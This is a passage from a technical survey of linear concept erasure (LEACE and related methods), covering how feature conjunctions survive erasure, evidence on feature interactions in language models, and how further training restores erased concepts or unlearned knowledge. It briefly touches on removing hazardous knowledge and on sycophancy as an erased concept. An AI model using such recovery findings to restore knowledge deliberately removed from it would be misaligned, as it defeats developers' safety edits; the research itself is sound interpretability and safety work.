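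When the conjunction has its own coordinate, the points stay distinct after erasure, but they are closer together when the features are rare. Before the edit, the first number differs by 2 between inputs with a and inputs without it. Afterwards the smallest difference is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the frequency of each feature in the data used to fit the eraser. This is 0.67 when p is 0.5 and 0.18 when p is 0.1. Exact activations would still be enough to tell the points apart, but in a real network, other features and noise also affect the same coordinates and could obscure a difference of 0.18. Because p depends on the fitting data, the developer's choice of examples affects how well a conjunction survives.

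If an eraser retains both features, their combination can still be recovered. But an eraser can also damage both features and leave their XOR fully readable, as the XOR calculation for unequal frequencies showed. A developer who finds that both features are damaged therefore cannot conclude that the combination is gone.

### The price of complete erasure

An eraser can remove a conjunction completely if it damages an ingredient in the right places. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound on what such an eraser can keep. If the edited activation Z carries no information about the concept A, then

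I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where X is the original activation, I is mutual information, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. For AND with the activation (a, b), this is 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits. Complete erasure thus has to destroy at least as much information as the label contains.

An eraser can reach the limit in this example. It leaves every input that lacks a feature unchanged and replaces each activation at (1, 1) with a random choice among the other three points. The label is then true a quarter of the time at each remaining point, which matches its overall rate, so the activation carries no information about the label. Reading a alone still gives the right value 83 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent after LEACE. The replacement must be random, because always moving (1, 1) to (−1, −1) would leave 0.31 bits of information about the label.

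The same paper also gives a lower bound on the leakage of an incomplete eraser. An edit that keeps u bits about the original activation must leave at least u − H(X | A) bits about the concept. In the AND example, LEACE keeps 1.5 bits about the activation and leaves 0.31 bits about the concept, which is exactly this minimum. No method that kept as much information about the activation could have leaked less.

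The bound is encouraging for rare conjunctions, because one that is true for 1 input in 1,000 carries only about 0.011 bits, which makes the unavoidable average loss tiny. That loss falls on inputs where both features occur, where a developer might accept it. Finding the edit is harder, because it has to recognise the combination and change the activation accordingly. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that erasing a concept from all nonlinear readers without destroying much else is intractable unless the developer knows in detail how the data are generated. The toy example meets that condition because it has only four possible activations, all with known probabilities.

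### What class covariances carry

LEACE equalises the class averages but not the spread around them. In the XOR case, each number has variance 1 in both classes, but their covariance is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ, so the classes lie along the two diagonals of a square. In both AND cases, the true class sits on a single point after the edit and the false class spreads around it.

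*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem behind LEACE to readers that use this extra information. A polynomial reader of degree N can multiply up to N of the activation's numbers together before adding up the results. Under losses such as cross-entropy, it can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average of every such product is the same in every class. Degree 1 gives LEACE's condition of equal class means. Degree 2 also requires equal averages of all pairwise products, which, once the means are equal, amounts to equal class covariances.

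Some combinations would remain recoverable even if the class covariances matched. If d is a third independent feature and the label is the product abd, the classes have the same means and covariances, because any pair of the features is independent of the label. A reader that multiplies all three numbers still recovers the label perfectly. More generally, no polynomial reader of degree less than k can recover the product of k such features.

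The experiments in *MANCE* indicate how much information the covariances carry in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They test three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). After LEACE edited middle-layer activations, a newly trained nonlinear probe beat the majority guess by 18.6 percentage points on average. Projecting out the two leading directions of difference between the class covariances as well reduced the margin to 8.9 points, so about half of it was tied to those two directions. The rest could come from smaller covariance differences or from higher-order products, which the experiment does not separate.

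The additional projection also did more damage to other concepts. LEACE alone lowered accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when erasing gender, by at most one point in 38 of 39 settings. With the projection added, that was true in only 30.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues found a clear case in DINOv2, an image model (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). They trained it to distinguish land birds from water birds, then applied LEACE at the ninth layer to erase information about whether the background was land or water. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random image with one background above a random image with the other, so 0.5 is chance. A newly trained linear probe scored 0.59 and a nonlinear one above 0.98. The two background classes had the same mean, but their covariances were oriented differently.

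A background is not obviously a combination of features, but it can end up encoded as part of one. Take the neuron that adds a and b and sets negative results to zero. Its output is (1 + a + b + ab)/2. Suppose a developer erases b, and the linear part of b disappears from the layer. The product ab, an XOR-like combination of the two features, can remain. It equals b when a is +1 and −b when a is −1, so anyone who can also read a can recover b. Fel and colleagues derive a version of this for features that vary continuously, in which the remaining term is ab divided by the larger of |a| and |b|. If a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, this term is uncorrelated with either, so linear erasure of b leaves it in place.

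Information of this kind may be harder for a network to learn from. When Quirke and Belrose used LEACE to equalise the class means in three image datasets, every type of network they trained learned more slowly and finished with a higher loss. Making the networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not seem to help. These networks were trained from scratch on the edited images, whereas a language model's later layers may already have learned to use products of features.

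### Information a reader can extract and information a model uses

The argument from retained ingredients is about what someone could compute from an activation. It does not establish that the model computes the combination or that its answers depend on it. A model that uses a concept must have information about it in its activations, but the softmax example showed that activations can also contain information about a concept the model does not use.

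Further processing can never add to the information about a concept that an unrestricted probe can extract, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that this does not generally hold for restricted probes such as linear ones, which is why their four-class classifier could make a guarded concept linearly readable again. Linear guardedness at one layer therefore does not limit what a linear probe may find at the next.

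Whether a network can still use an erased feature depends on the layers after the eraser. In a small synthetic network, Fel and colleagues refitted a linear eraser every ten training steps, until the network carried the unwanted feature as a product with other features. With a nonlinear block after the eraser, the network's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, close to the best possible 80.6 per cent. With only a linear output after the eraser, accuracy fell to 50 per cent because the network could not decode the product, although a nonlinear probe could still explain 93 per cent of the feature's variance.

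A less controlled example comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), which used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent. Within one attention sub-layer, a step that moves information between tokens, the measure was nearly as linearly decodable as if there had been no edit. The paper attributes this to the edit leaving in place the information from which the model can form the measure. This fits the argument from ingredients, but LEACE's guarantee applied only to the average activation over all tokens, so the attention step could also have recovered the measure by combining linear information left in individual tokens.

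Detecting a combination of features is also different from knowing what follows from it, which matters for hazardous knowledge. Suppose an activation still encodes the first name Michael and the surname Jordan after erasure. A probe can detect both names, but someone who has never heard of the player learns nothing about basketball from this, since both names were already in the prompt. The link from the names to the sport is in the weights of the later layers, which the eraser does not change.

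## Evidence that language models store knowledge in feature combinations

The names-and-sports example shows that a model can depend on a combination of features, but not how common this is. Features can lie along directions even if a layer does not process each one independently of the rest, because the layer can read two directions linearly and then respond only when both features are present.

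### Looking up a fact from two names

The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original activation. The lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) use Michael Jordan to illustrate how such a layer could look up a fact. In the example, a is 1 when "Michael" is present, b is 1 when "Jordan" is present, and each is otherwise 0. A neuron that computes a + b − 1 and sets negative results to zero outputs 1 only when both names are present. The second matrix then adds the direction for "plays basketball", multiplied by that output.

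Pythia 2.8B relies on a combination of features to recall which sport an athlete plays. A linear probe could identify the sport well only some layers after the model had added the vectors for the athlete's two names together. Linear steps alone cannot make a property linearly readable if it wasn't already, so the layers in between must have combined the names nonlinearly.

### How one layer computes many conjunctions

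Using a separate neuron to compute the AND of each pair of features would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that each neuron can help compute the AND of many pairs if only a few features are present at a time. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its threshold so that it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of a particular pair, they average the outputs of all neurons connected to both features. When both are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. When only one is present, a neuron outputs more than zero only if another feature in its subset is also present, which is rare, so the average stays near 0.

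An average is a linear function, so a linear probe can read every one of these conjunctions, even though no neuron is devoted to any of them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) show that when inputs and outputs also share neurons, computing m conjunctions takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, and they construct a network that comes close to this minimum. Doubling the number of neurons therefore allows nearly four times as many conjunctions.

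Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable, so a network may not need training to do this. Suppose each neuron receives two features with random weights u and v, and we split the neurons into two groups by whether u and v have the same sign. The groups have the same average output when only one feature is present, but the same-sign group has a higher average when both are present, because its weights reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling. The difference between the two averages therefore detects the conjunction. Finding a conjunction in a model's activations with a linear probe is thus weak evidence that the model uses it.

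### The XOR experiments

If a linear probe can read a, b and their AND, it can also read their XOR, because XOR equals a + b − 2·AND when the features are coded as 0 and 1. In 2024 the AI researcher Sam Marks tested whether language models make XORs readable for features there is no reason to combine, and he expected that they don't.

Marks used 1,500 statements that place a city in a country, along with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the others, so the statements varied in whether the speaker is Alice, whether they contain "not", and whether they are true. He took the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, at layer 14 on the final full stop, and trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the data. On the remaining 20 per cent, the probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect in every case he tried.

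The baseline for these scores is 75 per cent, not 50, because a linear classifier can reach 75 per cent using only the separate features. If two features are independent and each is present half the time, "at least one is present" agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations. Near-perfect accuracy is well above this baseline. But in a quick attempt on a different model, another researcher combined the Alice label with the sentiment of product reviews and got no more than 75 per cent for the XOR, despite accuracy above 90 per cent on each feature. The effect may therefore depend on the model or the features.

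In a variation that comes close to a test of linear erasure, Marks split the statements into those with "not" and those without it, and subtracted each group's mean activation from the activations in that group. The two groups then had equal means, so a linear probe could no longer detect "not". Linear probes could still detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not", and the XOR of "not" and "true". They could also detect "Alice", so "not" could still be recovered by combining the readings for "Alice" and for the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

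### Useful computation or by-product

Some of these XORs are useful to a model. The XOR of "true" and "not" indicates whether the city is in the country named, whatever the wording, and a model needs this to judge the statement. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning, but a model might compute it anyway if early layers prepare many combinations in case a later layer needs one. Nobody has shown that models do this.

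The combination could also be there by chance, as in Hänni and colleagues' random layers. Marks repeated the experiment after shuffling the model's weights and concluded that chance alone did not explain the result. This test is not decisive, because small random networks can make XORs readable if their inputs contain each feature in duplicate, and a trained model may have such redundancy that shuffling destroys.

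Marks gave most weight to a third explanation, in which XORs are a by-product of useful computation. A trained model computes many features, and some happen to correlate with "Alice and not" more than with either part. A probe can add up these weak signals. The model may also represent "Alice" slightly differently in negated statements, for instance because the same attention heads carry both pieces of information. Any such systematic difference partly encodes the product of the two features. Both explanations predict that the XOR should account for less of the variation in the activations than either feature does, and it did. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared on the first and "Alice" on the third, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards.

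No layer can make every combination linearly readable. A theorem by Forster implies that activations need at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read the XOR of any subset of n independent features. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, too few for 25 features. There are far fewer XORs of pairs, so the limit leaves plenty of room for them.

Even some XORs of two features are hard for linear probes to read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that other researchers trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour is the XOR of whose stone it is and whose turn it is, since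 the current player's stones are black on black's turn and white on white's. The model apparently had a direction for ownership but no good one for colour.

Where XOR directions do exist, they complicate the choice of data for fitting an eraser. Suppose that a and b are +1 or −1 and the activation is (a, s·ab), where s is the relative strength of the product. If a developer fits LEACE for a on text where b is always +1, the activation is (a, s·a) and LEACE deletes the direction (1, s). On text where b is −1, the activation is (a, −s·a), and the edit leaves a component of length 2s/√(1 + s²) from which a can still be read. If s is 1, the edit removes nothing from this second kind of text. If s is 0.3, about 55 per cent of the activation's original length remains. A feature that seemed erased could therefore reappear on prompts of a kind missing from the fitting data.

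### Reading interactions from the weights

Probes establish that a combination is readable, but not which layer computed it or how. In most networks the nonlinearity makes this hard to work out from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a type of layer that avoids the problem. Each neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the activation and multiplies them:

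(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ.

The weights wᵢvⱼ measure exactly how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Language models with bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than those with SwiGLU, which is common in current models.

Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear model on simple children's stories. They identified one layer's input and output features using sparse autoencoders, which express activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. One output feature responds to words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. The largest interactions between its input features resemble an AND gate, in that negation features and features that would otherwise predict negative words have a strong effect together but little effect alone.

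The full table of interactions for this output can be broken down into patterns called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. Two stood out, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. A pair of nearly equal size and opposite sign amounts to a product of two directions, because (p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq, where p and q are the input's components along those directions. Predictions from these two patterns alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's strength, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

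Pearce and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, but they also tested how broadly the finding holds. In three bilinear models, two patterns were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs where they were active. A bilinear layer without bias terms can only multiply, so its design guarantees interactions. The more informative result is that so few products account for most of each feature. An ordinary layer might spread the same computation over many neurons.

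### How large the interactions are

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, measured interactions between features in OpenLLaMA-3B, a conventional language model. He trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on the activations of layer 16, then trained a second model to predict the part of the activation that the autoencoder had missed. The second model used a weighted sum of the features and products of feature pairs. It reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4 per cent. The weighted sum accounted for 95.5 per cent of the size of the correction, and the products accounted for 4.5 per cent.

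Claflin then trained the autoencoder and both kinds of correction together. He replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became. The table gives the improvement over the autoencoder alone.

| Measure | Sums only | Products only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the original predictions | 50.9% | 8.6% | 51.9% |
| Loss on text prediction | 25.7% | 4.2% | 26.2% |

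On their own, the products achieve about a sixth of the total improvement in the first row. Adding them to the sums contributes only one more percentage point, so most of what they capture is also available linearly.

These figures may understate the interactions. The second model describes each feature's interactions with 300 numbers, too few to represent an arbitrary table of pairs among 50,000 features. The scores are also averages over Wikipedia text, so an interaction that matters for one rare fact barely affects them. Claflin found that changing one interaction feature affected formal and emotional words in a way that was not the sum of two separate effects (p = 0.027). But he had picked that feature out of 7,500 because it was sensitive to this contrast, so the result is weak evidence that such effects are common.

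### The case that models read linearly

Several arguments suggest that nonlinear codes are of little use to a model. Elhage and colleagues argue that a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step only if it is represented linearly. Nonlinear codes are also fragile. A small disturbance e changes the output of a linear readout by the same amount whatever the input x. If the readout squares x instead, the output changes by 2xe + e², which depends on x, so in an activation with many overlapping features, the same interference would have a different effect each time.

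Much of the evidence is consistent with models representing concepts linearly. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), nonlinear probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons were not clearly better than linear probes at reading numbers from activations. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives an example from vision, in which the representation of an image with an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of the representations of the two objects. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* lists practical successes of linear methods, including that erasing a linear subspace can often remove a concept from a model.

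Known exceptions to linear representation sometimes disappear in larger networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and Manning (2024) trained networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, so no linear subspace isolates a single position's token, but larger networks used linear representations.

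A nonlinear probe's success may also reflect the probe more than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by fitting a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. Nonlinear maps fit almost perfectly throughout training, while the fit of linear maps tracked the network's own performance more closely. This suggests that the network used the linear form, but the paper does not formally justify that inference, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself.

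However, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of neurons needed to make all features linearly readable grows roughly as k², where k is the maximum number of features present at once. If nonlinear readers are allowed, the number grows roughly as k. Ten times as many simultaneous features would thus require about a hundred times as many neurons for linear reading, but about ten times as many for nonlinear reading. A network with too few neurons to make every feature linearly readable might therefore leave some readable only nonlinearly, although the proof does not show that any real network does so.

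If the linear view is right, products left over after linear erasure may often be useless to the model, even when a nonlinear probe can find them. That would make linear erasure more useful for changing what a model does. But a model that reads everything linearly can still store many facts that depend on two features together. For example, the neuron that looks up Michael Jordan's sport reads both names linearly, and the threshold that follows combines them.

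### Weekdays on a circle

Some features are circular rather than single directions or products. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped similar sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months. The researchers then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

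To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. The circle therefore holds nearly everything about the starting day that the models need for this task.

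How well linear erasure works on a circle depends on the labels. If the developer labels all seven days, LEACE makes their means equal, which collapses the plane to a point and removes the day completely. If the label is only "weekend" and the days are evenly spaced, LEACE deletes just the axis through Wednesday and the midpoint between Saturday and Sunday. Along the remaining axis, Wednesday is at 0, the weekend days are at ±0.43, Tuesday and Thursday at ±0.78, and Monday and Friday at ±0.97. A linear probe can no longer detect the weekend, but all seven days are still at different points, so a classifier with two thresholds on each side of zero can identify the weekend every time.

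The arithmetic itself is a feature interaction. Across the 49 questions, each starting day leads to every answer exactly once, and so does each number of days, so neither one alone gives any information about the answer. If α is the angle of the starting day and β is the angle to move, the answer's first coordinate is cos α cos β − sin α sin β, a difference of two products. Engels and colleagues do not establish that the models compute it this way. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* (2026) reported a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

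Circular features may be unusual. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 and found few others they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* explains that sparse autoencoders can also obscure curved structures, because each of their features is a straight line and captures only part of a curve.

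### Hazardous knowledge

These experiments all used harmless material, such as city names, weekdays, children's stories and encyclopedia text. They apply only by analogy to the knowledge that WMDP tests, and the analogy is strongest for single facts. A question about a named organism or piece of software usually asks for a property of something identified by several tokens together. A model that answers from memory probably has to combine those tokens first, as Pythia does with athletes' names. At a layer after the model has looked up the answer, that answer may well have its own direction, which a linear eraser could delete there.

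Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose two parts often appear together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer relations, such as companies and their chief executives. Specialised technical knowledge is also rare in general web text, so it might lack a clean linear direction even when the model can retrieve it.

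The analogy is weaker for hazardous procedures, which consist of several facts in the right order. The XOR, bilinear and autoencoder results do not measure whether a model stores such a procedure as a unit or assembles it as it writes. Products make up a small share of Claflin's reconstructions, but this does not answer the question either, because a procedure that almost never comes up would barely affect an average.

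A direct test would vary the ingredients separately. Let S₁₁ be the score a model gives an answer when both ingredients are in the prompt, S₁₀ and S₀₁ the scores with only one of them, and S₀₀ the score with neither. Then S₁₁ − S₁₀ − S₀₁ + S₀₀ is zero if the ingredients contribute independently, and large if the answer depends on their combination. Measuring this before and after linear erasure would show whether erasure had weakened the model's use of the combination or only its response to the separate ingredients.

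## How later layers and further training rebuild an erased concept

A linear eraser edits the activation at one layer. Computation in later layers can make the erased concept linearly readable again, and so can further training, which changes the layers before and after the eraser. The clearest evidence comes from networks, most of them very small, in which researchers know the concept and can follow its encoding.

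### An image model recovers a background within two layers

Fel and colleagues erased the background from DINOv2's ninth layer while they were still training the whole network. In their 2,066 training pictures, every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water, so the network could have classified the birds from the background alone. They scored probes at each layer by AUROC, the same ranking score as before, on which guessing gets 0.5.

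At the ninth layer, only nonlinear probes still detected the background well. A newly trained linear probe scored 0.59, and one trained before the edit scored 0.44. Within two layers, both kinds of linear probe worked again. The older probes use fixed directions, so their success there suggests that the later layers represented the background much as they had before the edit.

When the researchers applied LEACE, INLP or a simple projection at the last layer rather than earlier, neither linear nor nonlinear probes could recover the background.

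The later layers were trained with the eraser in place, so the experiment does not show whether they could have recovered the background without that training.

### What a single neuron leaves behind

A nonlinear layer could bring the background back. For example, suppose a neuron adds two features, a and b, and sets negative sums to zero, an operation known as ReLU. The concept to erase is b, which is either 1 or −1, and a is either 3 or −3.

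| a | b | Neuron's output | Output minus b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When a is 3, the output changes by as much as b does, but when a is −3, the output is zero whatever b is. On average, the output changes by half as much as b, and an eraser can remove this linear part. After the subtraction in the last column, the average output is 1.5 for both values of b, so the class means are equal. But raising b from −1 to 1 still raises the result by 1 when a is 3 and lowers it by 1 when a is −3.

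For any a and b, the neuron's output is

ReLU(a + b) = ½[a + max(|a|, |b|)] + ½[b + m],

where m = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|) = ab / max(|a|, |b|).

The first bracket is the same for b and −b. The second contains b, which linear erasure removes, and m, which it doesn't. Fel and colleagues call m a compressed product because it has the same sign as ab but only the magnitude of the smaller feature. If a is independent of b and symmetric around zero, m is uncorrelated with b, because changing the sign of a changes the sign of m without changing b.

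A linear layer cannot recover b from m, because a weighted sum of numbers uncorrelated with b is also uncorrelated with b. A nonlinear layer that receives both m and a can recover b as |m + a| − |a| when |a| is at least as large as |b|. Four ReLU neurons are enough, two for each absolute value. When |a| is smaller than |b|, the formula gives the sign of b but not its size.

The formula holds for any weights, so a layer that combines the concept with other features produces such products even before training. In small untrained networks, Fel and colleagues found that after linear erasure a linear probe could not recover the concept, but a nonlinear probe still explained 94 to 95 per cent of its variance. For DINOv2, they show only that the background survived in the class covariances, not that it took exactly this form.

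### Training with a fixed projection

Further training can also restore a concept in linear form. The mathematics is simplest in a network with two linear layers. The first turns an input x into the activation Vx, a projection P deletes the directions that encoded the concept, and the second outputs w·(PVx). Let c be the concept's value in the input and v the column of V that multiplies it, so the network writes the concept along v. Fel and colleagues derive how gradient descent changes v:

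dv/dt = −E[εc] · Pw,

where ε measures the error in the prediction (for squared loss, the prediction minus the target) and E is the average over the training data.

In a well-trained network, E[εc] is zero because training has removed any correlation between the errors ε and the concept c. The projection P removes the concept's contribution to the output, so the errors begin to correlate with the concept. Further training then makes the concept's encoding vector v grow along Pw, the part of the second layer's weight vector w that remains after the projection. The second layer already reads other useful features along Pw. The old encoding does not change, because the projection blocks the gradient in the directions it deletes.

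The new encoding starts to grow at the first training step, even if the projection removed the old one exactly. In one simulation, the concept's correlation with the activation along the direction the second layer reads rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

In most modern networks, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Fel and colleagues show that further training then pushes every layer before the projection to a similar degree to rebuild the concept. The layers after the projection can also write along the deleted direction again, because the projection acts at only one point. Keeping that direction empty would require another projection after every later layer, as in concept scrubbing.

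A short training run may not undo the whole edit. If other features predict the concept well, the network can at first compensate by relying more on them. In the linear model, if these features account for 90 per cent of the concept's variance and training stops when this substitution peaks, the network regains all but about 2 per cent of the lost performance. Its output then depends on the concept only about half as strongly as before the edit. If training continues, the dependence returns in full. If the other features are independent of the concept, the network cannot substitute them for it, so stopping early has no benefit.

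All of this assumes the concept is useful for the training task. If the errors do not correlate with the concept, E[εc] is zero and this mechanism does not rebuild it.

### Refitting the projection

A developer who finds that the concept has moved can refit the projection. Fel and colleagues varied how often they refit it in their small synthetic network, with one nonlinear block before the eraser and one after. The network had learned to predict a label that depended on the concept and several other features, and it trained for another 6,000 steps after the first erasure.

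To check whether the network still relied on a linear encoding, they fitted a new projection and measured accuracy immediately after applying it. If the network did, accuracy should fall to the level the other features alone allow, or lower.

| Refitting | Runs | Concept variance a linear probe explains | Accuracy after fresh erasure | Best accuracy without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20, 50 or 100 steps | 1 each | 90–93% | about 50% | 65.2% |
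| Every 10 steps or more often | 1 each | at most 1.4% | 80% | 65.2% |
| Never | 5 | 100% | 57–60% | 60.8% |
| Every 20 steps | 5 | 12–27% | 79% | 60.8% |

The best possible accuracy with the concept was 80.6 per cent in the first two rows and 79.2 per cent in the others.

The first two rows come from a comparison that used a single random seed. When refitting was rare, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between refits, and a new erasure then removed it. Accuracy fell well below 65.2 per cent because the erasure also removed part of other useful features that shared the new encoding's direction.

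With frequent refitting, the network came to rely on the product instead of a linear encoding. A fresh erasure then barely affected accuracy, and a nonlinear probe explained 99 per cent of the concept's variance. A linear encoding grows quickly, but each refit deletes it while leaving the product in place, so the product builds up despite growing slowly. Its growth is slow because the later neurons at first have no suitable weights for reading it.

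The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is unreliable. When Fel and colleagues refitted every 20 steps in a separate experiment with five seeds, every run switched to the product after 600 to 800 steps, unlike the single run at the same interval.

When the eraser was followed only by a linear readout, which cannot decode the product, refitting the eraser every 20 steps reduced accuracy to chance after about 600 steps. Each refit removed some of the other useful features along with the concept.

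Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, refitted LEACE while training a larger network that compresses photographs of faces for transmission. The receiver should be able to tell whether a person is smiling but not whether the person is male. They point out that a trainable encoder can route private information around a fixed projection, so they refitted the projection every five passes through the data. The receiver then recognised smiles with 86.3 per cent accuracy, against 60.7 per cent when they applied LEACE only after training.

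Refitting thus preserved performance on the useful task, but the experiment provides little evidence that it protected the private attribute. A nonlinear classifier predicted sex with 55.3 per cent accuracy whether Eid and colleagues used the full system or switched off LEACE and every other privacy measure. Knowing only whether the person was smiling would be enough to predict sex with 58 per cent accuracy. There was so little information to protect that we cannot tell from this experiment whether refitting pushes a concept into a nonlinear form at this scale.

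### Networks that learn AND clauses

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied how networks lose and regain conjunctions. They trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfies at least one clause of a formula. Each clause is an AND of yes-or-no variables, and a typical formula has four clauses of four variables each. The networks are small enough that the clauses are visible in their weights. Some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of particular clauses, and others cancel false positives.

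They removed clauses with three unlearning methods, none of which is a linear projection:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.
- Distillation trains a new network, with random initial weights, to imitate the original on data that leave out the clause.

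The researchers tuned each method so that the network no longer detected the erased clause but still detected the others. They then trained the edited networks further and recorded when each one again recognised 80 per cent of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause. The table gives the median time among the runs that recovered, and the share of runs that had not recovered after 60 epochs. The paper reports times in steps in some places and epochs in others, so they are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute figures.

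| Method | Further training data | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses that share variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Erased clause | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses | 37 (54% failed) | 25 (17% failed) |
| Gradient ascent | All clauses | 9 | 8 |
| Task vector | Erased clause | 10 | 5 |
| Task vector | Other clauses | 14 (17% failed) | 6 |
| Task vector | All clauses | 10 | 6 |
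| Distillation | Erased clause | 17 | 14 |
| Distillation | Other clauses | all failed | 59 (94% failed) |
| Distillation | All clauses | all failed | all failed |

Distillation is a useful baseline because its new network never trained on examples of the erased clause. With further training on the erased clause, networks edited by gradient ascent or the task-vector method recovered it in roughly 35 to 60 per cent of the time the distilled network needed to learn it. Those two methods had barely changed the pattern of weights for the clause. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, the cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.017, compared with about 1 for distillation.

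More surprisingly, networks often recovered the clause from data that contained no examples of it. Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations. The edit might be so shallow that almost any change to the weights would undo it, or the clause might share features with other clauses, so that training on those restores the shared features. To decide between them, they compared how each neuron's weights changed during recovery with how they changed during erasure.

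Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery retraces the erasure in reverse and is not random drift. They measured how much of the length of the recovery change in the erased clause's weights lay along the line of the original edit. The averages ranged from 97 to 100 per cent after task-vector erasure and from 85 to 100 per cent after gradient ascent. A random change would give about 30 to 40 per cent for clauses of four to eight variables.

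This alignment may be weaker evidence for the shared-features explanation than it seems. When clauses do not share variables, the variables within a clause play identical roles, so almost any training would tend to change their weights together. Erasure and recovery could then lie along the same line because of this symmetry. Comparing the last two columns provides independent evidence for the explanation, since training on other clauses restored the erased clause faster and more often when they shared variables with it. Hazardous conjunctions whose component features are also used in legitimate knowledge would resemble the clauses with shared variables.

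### When a suppressed feature can be restored

*Hidden not Deleted* examines suppression in networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature appears in 10 per cent of inputs. In 100 of the networks, two features, A and B, lie in exactly opposite directions, so no linear map can delete B and keep A. In a set of 30 similar networks, LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502 but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A.

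Such pairs can also arise on their own. When networks learned their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5 per cent of runs if they occurred independently and in 48 per cent if they never occurred together.

An alternative is to leave the activation alone and train the network to keep its output for B close to zero. This hid B without affecting A. To compute the output for B, the network adds a constant, called the bias, to a score and sets negative sums to zero. Training changed the weights and the bias until the sum was negative for almost every input. The score still rose when B was present, but setting negative sums to zero hid the increase.

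Restoring only the bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC for B from 0.505 to 0.815 across the 100 networks. At a threshold with a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent, the restored output detected B in 35.5 per cent of the inputs that had it. The recovery was partial and required a saved copy of the old bias.

A larger output alone does not show recovery. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score also increased the output for B, but the increase was greatest on inputs that contained A and not B. The AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Testing only inputs with B would not have revealed this.

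How well the bias worked depended on the rest of the network:

| Network | Before suppression | After suppression | Bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
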